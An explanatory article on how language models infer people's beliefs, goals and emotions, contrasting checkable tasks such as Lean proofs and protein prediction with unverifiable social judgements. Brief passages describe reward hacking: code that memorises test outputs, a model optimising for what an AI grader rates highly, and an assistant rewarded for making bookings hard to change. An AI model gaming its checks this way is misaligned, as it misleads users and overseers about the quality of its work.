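# How well language models infer people's goals, preferences and emotions

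## What a model has to work out about a person

Mental-state inference means working out what someone believes, wants or feels from what they say or do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now need this ability because people use them for therapy, education and personal assistance (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*).

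Most cases are more ordinary than therapy. Suppose a customer has been messaging a travel company's booking assistant, which runs on a language model and has offered three flights. The customer writes, "Fine, just book whichever flight." The customer may not care which flight it is, or may care but have given up explaining. The message fits both readings, and the assistant has to act either way.

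The assistant's guess about the customer can be right or wrong whether or not the assistant has feelings of its own or understands anything in some deeper sense. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish using a model to assess people from studying the model's own psychology, and warn that the two need different standards of evaluation.

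### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

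Developers repeat this over a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. For this stage, nobody has to label which sentences are sarcastic or which authors were frightened.

At this point a model continues documents, which makes it a clumsy assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on human ratings. People judge the model's answers, and training makes the model give the kind they favoured more often. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses workers from outside platforms for this "preference selection", according to the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. A rating records what the rater thought of the answer. If raters favour an apologetic reply to the flight customer, the model will apologise more often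 in similar situations, even though the raters never met the customer and can't confirm that there was anything to apologise for.

The last ingredient is training on tasks with checkable answers. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. This works very well when a program can check the answer, but a guess about what the customer felt has no known answer to be checked against.

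### Why text might teach a model about minds

Language models may learn some psychology without being explicitly taught it, because much of what people write concerns reasons, wishes and feelings. These fill novels, advice columns, complaints and forum quarrels, and predicting the next line of a quarrel well depends partly on what each side wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes prediction training as the stage at which models learn to simulate diverse characters. In this account, later training draws out and refines one of those characters, the assistant that users talk to.

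*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a more formal version of the argument. An author has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, uses these to form an intention to communicate something, and writes to carry out that intention. The training data contains only the words, but because beliefs and desires shaped them, a model that predicts the words well should form some internal representation of those beliefs and desires, just as models learn grammar without being given the rules.

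Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and the text never stated the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each ten statements long. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state five tokens into an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The network's internal state therefore contained information about the author, and that information affected what the network wrote next.

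Andreas describes a similar case with real text. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted the hidden ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. The result is striking, but reviews are about the easiest case because people write them to state an opinion, unlike a message such as "Fine, just book whichever flight".

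Developmental psychology gives the argument some support. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the view that children learn about other minds partly through language, from verbs like "know" and "believe" and from sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". If that is right, a system that has only language should be able to learn some of the same things.

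*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested 41 openly available models on stories in which someone moves an object, with or without the main character watching. The models had to predict where the character would think the object was. The best model got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people, and only 14 of the 41 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The models were small by current standards, and the larger ones tended to do better, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

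A side finding better illustrates how models learn from text. Both people and models are more likely to assume that John is mistaken when they read "John thinks the book is in the..." than when they read "John looks for the book in the...". The effect was at least as large in some of the models as in people. English speakers tend to say "thinks" when there is some doubt, and any system can pick up that pattern from word counts.

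### What text leaves out

A text usually doesn't state a person's mental state. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) says that, in general, the surface of a text carries less direct information about what the speakers have in mind than about grammar.

Text leaves out tone of voice. Said aloud, "fine" can be cheerful, flat or furious, depending on pitch and timing. GPT-6 Astra's training data includes over a million hours each of audio and video, but OpenAI notes that transcripts, captions or metadata replace part of it, and a transcript omits cues such as a sigh before a word. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text and images but no audio or video. Both companies' training data includes more than a billion images, and photographs do contain faces, but they rarely come with a note from the subject about what he or she was feeling.

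A model also lacks shared history with the person. A colleague might know that this customer missed a connection last month and has sworn off layovers. The booking assistant has only the conversation and whatever records the travel company gave it. Andreas makes the related point that children learn what words mean while watching people use them in situations the children can see, whereas a model trained on text doesn't see those situations.

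A model also has to work out facts that people seldom write down, such as that one can see into a clear bag. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a well-known example. In a standard psychological test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often still predicted that the character would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues (2025) later traced many such errors to a gap in knowledge about bags. Many of the errors went away when the story stated that the character could see the contents. Newer models may well handle this story correctly, but it shows that an apparent mistake about what someone believes can come from a mistake about the physical world.

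People also leave things out on purpose. Someone who takes a trip to avoid a family gathering probably won't tell the booking assistant that reason.

### Five things to infer from one message

A model has to make several different guesses to answer "What does the customer want?" The table lists them separately, assuming the customer is flying to a meeting on Tuesday morning.

| Term | Meaning | A guess about the customer | What would show the guess to be right |
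|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person takes to be true | All three flights land before the meeting | The customer's answer to "When do these flights land?" |
| Goal | The outcome a person is trying to bring about | Being in the room when the meeting starts | The customer turns down any flight that lands too late |
| Motive | The reason for pursuing that goal | Fear of losing a client | The customer's own explanation, if it is candid |
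| Preference | A ranking of one option over another | The direct flight over the cheaper one with a stop | The customer's choice with both flights and their prices in view |
| Emotional state | What a person feels at a given time | Irritation with the assistant | The customer's own report, made at the time |

These guesses can conflict. Suppose the belief in the first row is false, and one of the three flights lands at noon on Tuesday. Then "whichever" includes a flight the customer would have refused if they had seen the timetable. An assistant that takes the message literally could book that flight, which the customer said was acceptable but which defeats the purpose of the trip.

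Goal and motive are easy to confuse because a sentence like "she wants to get to Chicago for the client" contains both. The same goal can have different motives, which affect what help would be welcome. A customer who fears losing the client will probably pay extra for an earlier flight, while one who is going only because the boss insists might be glad to hear that a video call would be enough.

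Taken literally, the message means the writer has no preference. That may be true, or the writer may prefer the direct flight and be tired of answering questions.

The emotional state is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. Ten people might all read the message as irritated when the customer was just typing with one thumb on a train platform. Their agreement would show only how the message comes across. Nearly every result in this field depends partly on whether researchers score such guesses against the person's own report, other people's labels or later behaviour.

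### Typical people, this person, and the next action

An assistant could get the flight message wrong in three quite different ways, and a single score for "social understanding" can hide which.

A model might not know how people typically react, such as whether a curt "fine" after six messages usually signals annoyance. This is about people in general, and text contains plenty of evidence on it.

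A model might be right about customers in general and still be wrong about this one, who perhaps writes curtly to everyone. The mistake follows naturally from how models learn. In Andreas's account, the training data mixes everybody's writing, and a model starts a new conversation uncommitted to any particular set of beliefs, then narrows the possibilities as the context grows. With five words and no history, it has little to use except what is typical of customers.

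A model might also infer correctly that a customer is irritated and wants a direct flight, and say so if asked, but still book a flight with a long layover.

Later sections examine all three failures. There is good evidence for something close to the third. Saxena and colleagues used a set of short stories with matching questions about what a character knows, what the character will do next, and how to judge the action. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Because the model did much worse than that, it seems to have been predicting behaviour as if the character knew everything the reader knew, rather than guessing. This pattern was not visible in its overall score of 51.5%.

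A reminder of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief extra training raised it to 69.7%. The gap also depends a lot on the test. On a different set of stories, the same researchers found a gap of under 9 points between the two kinds of question for all three models they tested. On another set, one model did better on the supposedly harder kind.

Predicting what a character will do is still answering a question, but a booking assistant has to act. Riemer and colleagues (2025) call predicting other people's behaviour "literal" theory of mind and adapting one's own behaviour to other people "functional" theory of mind, and *DialToM* (2026) adopts these terms. By these definitions, both kinds of question in the Llama experiment tested literal theory of mind.

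Models do worse on tests that require them to act. In the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), where models control agents that have to coordinate with one another, seven leading models averaged 45% on questions about who believed what. All seven scored zero on completing the tasks reliably over repeated runs. A Gemini Pro model did best on the belief questions, with 63.3% correct, but finished only 6.7% of the tasks in an average single run. Coordination also requires planning, so much of the shortfall may not come from misjudging what others believe. Still, judging these models by their answers about beliefs would have badly overestimated how well they performed the tasks.

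*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for the gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the other person's mental state but the representation isn't connected to its choice of action. The effect of reminders supports the second explanation, at least for some models and tasks. The paper also suggests that models use what they know about minds only when the text looks like a theory-of-mind problem, such as a story about a character who leaves the room while someone moves a book, and not when it looks like an ordinary request, such as booking a flight.

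## Deciding whether a task has an answer that can be checked

A task is checkable if a formal procedure or a measurement can reliably mark a proposed answer right or wrong. Working out what the flight customer meant by "whichever" isn't checkable, because nobody can look up the answer. AI systems have done much of their most impressive work on checkable tasks, such as proving theorems and predicting the shapes of proteins. Some people think they succeed at these tasks because the answers can be checked. If so, models should be much worse at working out what people want and feel, where checks are poor or missing. The evidence supports a weaker version of that claim.

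### Checking a proof

In a formal check, a program accepts or rejects every step of an argument. The best-known example is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before.

An old trick proof shows the kind of mistake this catches. It starts with a = b and uses school algebra to reach (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b from both sides gives a + b = b, so 2 = 1. The mistake is cancelling a − b, which is zero, but a tired reader may miss it. In Lean, the cancelling rule requires a proof that the cancelled number isn't zero. No such proof exists here, so the argument fails at that line.

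It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. This is very useful for AI-written proofs, which can be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to check that proof at home. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

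A still longer proof followed in October, when Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

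The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many typos and wrong table entries. The worst concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, reached the same result by a different route. Human referees had accepted the flawed argument, which Lean's kernel would have rejected.

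Lean can check that a proof proves a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one the mathematicians had in mind. For example, the Xena post writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

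In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that fix the meaning of the statement take up about 5,600 lines. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a garbled version of the classification would very probably be false and so impossible to prove.

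Lean can have bugs, and in August 2026 its developers described one that affected the kernel. Proof checking is still reliable by ordinary standards, and much more reliable than any check on a guess about a person. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about people formalizing everything in a hurry, but they consider it clear that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems.

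### Comparing a predicted protein with a measured one

Protein researchers predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and check the prediction by measurement. Amino acids are small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists write the sequence as a string of letters. The chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the most famous system for this. Its 2020 version, AlphaFold2, starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up. Comparing them gives clues about the protein's shape. Suppose residue 30 is positively charged and residue 85 negatively charged, and that in species where the first has become negative, the second has become positive. The two residues probably touch in the folded protein, because a change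 in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too.

A neural network combines many such clues with what it learned from known structures to produce three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms, which it refines over several rounds by feeding its output back in as input. It also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part of the prediction will agree with experiment. A biologist can rely on the confident parts and ignore the rest. The organisers of the field's main contest, CASP (2026), consider a predicted structure without a reliable accuracy estimate to be of very limited value. They also report that predictors' accuracy estimates for their own protein structures are consistently reliable.

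The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure, by X-ray crystallography for example, provide its amino-acid sequence. Research groups submit predictions before the measured structure is public, so nobody can get a good score by remembering it. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predicted structures.

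The classic CASP score is the global distance test, or GDT. The scoring software lays the predicted chain over the measured one and asks what percentage of the residues are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a bit less than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.) GDT is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

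If 60% of residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 100% within 8, the GDT score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5. A residue within 1 ångström counts in all four percentages, while one that is 6 ångströms off counts only in the last. GDT therefore gives partial credit for near misses, unlike Lean, which either accepts or rejects a proof.

AlphaFold2 had a median GDT of 92.4 at the 2020 contest, where a score of about 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had broken up the team by August 2026 and that the system had largely done the job it was built for.

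Later contests mostly support that for single proteins. At the 2024 contest, the field as a whole missed no basic fold, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved. (A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit.) Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room to improve predictions of the chain's path, though local details can still be wrong.

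Predicting how several proteins fit together is much harder. More than 30% of the 2024 targets of this kind were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to antigens. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, each group got only about a quarter of these right. CASP describes the 2024 results overall as a possible plateau.

The 2026 contest ended with a conference in Rome at the end of November. A joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to the Xinhua story *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side, estimates the quality of each candidate structure and picks the best. The story gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

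Some proteins have no single correct shape, because parts of the chain may have no fixed position or because the protein switches between two or more shapes as it works. If experimenters have measured each shape separately, CASP can score the predictions in the usual way. If they have only less detailed data on the whole mixture of shapes, assessors calculate the data that the predicted mixture would have produced and compare it with the real data. This still checks predictions against measurements, but the check is weaker because different mixtures can produce similar data.

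General-purpose language models have recently started predicting protein structures too, and their results show why a blind contest matters. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI coding agents on a standard set of proteins. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that such models largely remember structures from their training data. A measured structure is an excellent check on a prediction's accuracy, but if it was in the training data, a match doesn't show that the model could predict a new one.

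### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can use a check to grade a finished system and, if the check takes few enough resources to run, to train one. Training with the 1-or-0 rewards described earlier is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts that average from each attempt's reward:

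advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The two right attempts get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The program then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as it sometimes finds a solution without help.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore want many problems that the model gets right only some of the time, and a check that is practical to run millions of times.

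The method reinforces anything that passes the check. If code is tested on only ten inputs, a program that stores the ten expected outputs gets the full reward. The check therefore has to be hard to fool as well as easy to run. Lean is unusually hard to fool, as long as the statement being proved is right.

*Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes answers that anyone can check, such as solutions to a coding task that comes with its own tests, from answers that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition. Training works in much the same way in both cases, because the trainer has the key. But when the model later works on a new problem without a key, it can't tell for certain whether it has succeeded. A coding agent can see that two tests fail and try again, whereas a booking assistant that has misread a customer may get no sign of its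 mistake.

In the much-discussed 2025 post *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, AI researcher Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. According to Wei's "verifier's law", how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. Wei predicts that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

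*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese-language discussion of Wei's post, lists Wei's five conditions for an easy check: there is an objective right and wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the reward is continuous, so that it ranks answers instead of just sorting them into good and bad. The 1-or-0 reward for a mathematics problem doesn't meet the last condition and still works very well, so the conditions are better read as advantages than as requirements.

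Guesses about people tend to be easy to make and hard to check. Anyone can write "the customer is irritated," but checking it means asking the customer, who may not answer, may not be frank, or may become irritated by the question.

### What helps a system learn a task

Four properties make it easier to train a model on a task. The first is a single right answer, so that feedback doesn't contradict itself. The second is that answers are easy to check, so developers can check any number of attempts. The third is a large supply of examples accurately labelled with the right answer, which can serve much the same purpose as an easy check. The fourth is that the right answer stays the same between training and use. The ratings below are rough judgements.

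| Task | One right answer? | Cheap check? | Plentiful accurate labels? | Target stays put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Many valid proofs, but each proof is clearly valid or invalid | Yes | Yes, because the checker can label any attempt | Yes |
| Predicting a single protein's shape | Usually | No, a new protein needs laboratory work | Yes, over 200,000 measured structures | Mostly, though some proteins change shape |
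| Answering a question about a false-belief story | Yes, if the story is clear | Yes, with an answer key | Yes, because writers or programs can produce more stories | Yes |
| Predicting a choice between options | Yes, the option the person took | Fairly cheap, if someone records the choice | Plentiful for crowds of shoppers, scarce for any one person | No, tastes and circumstances change |
| Identifying a felt emotion | Not always, since feelings can be mixed or vague | No | No, most labels come from observers | No, a mood can change in minutes |

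A false-belief story is one in which a character believes something untrue and the reader must predict what the character will do. Answers to these stories can be checked almost as well as answers in mathematics, because the writer decides what the character saw. Researchers can translate a story into a formal planning language and have a program compute the answer. This makes the stories convenient for testing and easy to train on, so a model might do very well on them without being much better at dealing with real people, because it isn't given a full account of what real people have witnessed.

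A prediction about a choice can be checked well, but the check covers only the choice itself. If the customer books the direct flight, we know what they chose, but not whether they preferred a direct flight or just clicked on the first result. Inferences about emotion are hard to check on every criterion. The closest thing to a measurement is the person's own report, which has its own problems.

Protein structure prediction is the most interesting row because its answers are slow and expensive to check. Determining one structure in a laboratory can take months or years, which is too slow for testing a model's guesses a million times during training. AlphaFold2 instead learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured and published over several decades.

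### Does checkability explain the successes?

Two projects from August 2026 make a good comparison because both concern AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

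Judgments about which research project is worth doing are much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. Nobody had carried out the projects, so the answer key was the preferences of experienced people. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

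To get an answer key that good, researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement between researchers at only 53% before the discussions, barely above chance. It rose to 68% when they used the revised scores and kept only those the researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% when they also dropped pairs of proposals whose scores were less than two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. The final test therefore covers the clearer cases, and the model still did much worse than people.

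The test has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on a model's score is about ten percentage points either way. A score of 60% is about 55 pairs right, compared with 46 for guessing. The result also depends on the kind of pair. When the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 matched the key on 69% of 74 pairs. When they answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered that question.

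Newer models haven't improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test with three of them in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with definite answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Performance on the two tests differs greatly, although people tend to group both abilities together as intelligence.

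The contrast between the two projects may be smaller than it looks, because the agents in the first could try a method, look at the measurements and try another, while the models in *TASTE* saw the proposals only once. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used very little text to reason and had no web search. Both the people and the model might do better with more time. The answer key also records opinions, so a model that disagreed with it could occasionally be right about which project would succeed.

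Another test, *TastyBench*, suggests that a measurable target isn't enough for models to do well. It asked them to predict which of two research papers would gather citations faster. Anyone can count citations, yet near-frontier models did badly. The paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research quality, but the models failed to predict the citations themselves. Checkable answers help a model learn when it is trained on many of them, but checkability alone doesn't give a model the ability. Some outcomes also depend on luck or on facts that aren't in the question.

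Fluent writing is the most obvious counterexample to the strong claim. Models learned to write fluently before anyone trained them on verifiable rewards, and no program can certify that a paragraph is good English. Next-token prediction does include a check, since the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, but this check doesn't measure fluency. Models became fluent as a by-product, because a model that predicts fluent text well can also produce it.

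Models could learn what people want from prediction in the same way, so they could be good at inferring goals or emotions even without a checker. But the lack of a checker rules out one very effective way of improving them and makes it harder to measure how good they are.

AlphaFold is the other problem for the strong claim, because it learned from plentiful labels without an easy way to check its answers. The same could work for some inferences about people, since online shops have records of enormous numbers of choices. For felt emotions, inaccurate labels are as much a problem as too few labels. A company could pay people to label a million messages as angry or calm, but the labels would record observers' opinions. Adding more of them would teach a model very precisely how messages strike observers, which may differ from what the writers felt.

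The important thing therefore seems to be a large supply of accurate feedback about what one actually wants. A checker that is easy to run produces it on demand, past measurements can provide it in bulk, and ordinary text provides some of it indirectly. Checkability also affects where companies put their effort, since a laboratory can more easily show that its model has proved a theorem than that it has understood a customer. That choice may account for some of the gap between how well models do at mathematics and at social judgement.

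There is some evidence that the newest models can be strong on checkable tasks but weak at understanding what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one reviewer's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions, and it can't show that training on checkable tasks caused the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did concede when the model came out that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

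Performance at work is also mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capability. Real work differs from a benchmark in many ways besides whether answers can be checked, so this is weak evidence about why the models fell short. It is still a good reason not to infer a model's judgement from its mathematics scores.

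People can sometimes make a task more checkable by preparing for it, as Wei points out. A travel company could record whether customers change or cancel a flight within a day of the assistant booking it, and treat an unchanged booking as a success. This would be cheap and cover thousands of customers, but it would also count bookings that customers hated and kept only to avoid dealing with the assistant again. Training the assistant on this measure would therefore reward it for making bookings tedious to change.

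## Choosing what counts as right, and the best possible score

A travel company might count its assistant's guess about what a customer wanted as right if the customer leaves the booking unchanged. That is the company's criterion, the standard it uses to score the guesses. It could instead ask customers what they wanted, pay people to judge from the conversations whether the assistant understood, or test the assistant on invented conversations with the answers written in advance. The same assistant might score well on one criterion and badly on another.

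| Criterion | What it measures | When to choose it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the person says they believe, want or feel | The question is about that person's own state, and someone can ask them soon afterwards | People may be tactful or forgetful, or mistaken about their own reasons |
| Observer label | How a message or a face strikes other people | The question is about impressions, such as whether a reply sounds rude | Observers can all agree and all be wrong |
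| Later behaviour | What the person goes on to do | The system has to anticipate an action, such as a cancellation | People often act for reasons that have little to do with what they prefer |
| Answer key | Agreement with whoever wrote the test | The writer decides the facts, as in a false-belief story | The key may only record an opinion, and the test may not resemble real life |

### What people can report about themselves

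Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links...* that the standard for a correct answer about thoughts and feelings more or less has to come from the person who has them. People's accounts of their reasons are more doubtful.

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered.

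In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, memorising the pair doubled how often students gave the related word (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

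Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. On this view, their explanations are right when the real cause is obvious, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit them. They also accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. So if the flight customer says "I'm annoyed because of the price", that is better evidence of the annoyance than of its cause.

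In 1978 Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute the theory as stated and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. Their reanalysis of one study found clear signs that people did have access to their mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to say what they think an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

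A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics of introspection confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper might describe making a decision quite accurately without knowing what influenced it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know what caused the decision.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence against Nisbett and Wilson. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, with nine attributes listed for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. On average, a person's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies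 of homes and 0.57 in the study of films (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Around half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly.

The attributes were on the screen and obviously relevant, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson would expect good reports under those conditions. But Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for accuracy. The outsiders' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something that the choices didn't reveal. An evaluator can reasonably trust someone who says that price mattered more than the layover, but the same person is unreliable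 on whether the order of the flights on the page mattered.

### What observers can read from a face

Some companies have experimented with software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. A 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of emotion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), the reviewers accept that such software might detect facial movements but say it doesn't detect their psychological meaning.

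A later study from Barrett's group, described in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, found that famous actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces, and that similar faces didn't reliably express the same emotion. If scowls had evolved to communicate anger, the actors should have scowled when they portrayed anger and only then. The actors were performing, so the study is better evidence of how people portray emotions than of what a face does when someone is really angry.

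In a commentary published with the 2019 review, Cowen and colleagues replied that the argument was mostly about six basic emotions and their textbook faces. They think people express dozens of emotions through face, voice and body together, so the failure of six simple rules doesn't settle how much expressions can reveal. They may well be right, and an unreliable sign can still carry some information. But even if observers can tell dozens of expressions apart, that doesn't show that the people they observe feel the corresponding emotions, just as readers' labels don't show what the writer of a message felt.

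Observer labels are the right criterion when the question is about impressions. If the travel company wants to know whether its assistant sounds condescending, a panel of readers is more useful than the assistant's intended tone or the opinion of a single customer, who may be unusually forgiving.

### When behaviour and answer keys mislead

The stockings experiment also shows that behaviour can be misleading evidence of what people prefer. A shop that recorded only the choices would have concluded that people preferred one pair, although the pairs were identical.

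Behaviour and self-report can also be almost unrelated. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which volunteers agreed to a second round of electric shocks. Those who had been given only a flimsy reason for agreeing showed weaker physical reactions and learned better during the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson could find the correlation between reports and behaviour for five studies of this general kind, and in those it was close to zero. Even perfect predictions of the behaviour would therefore have been almost no help in predicting the reports.

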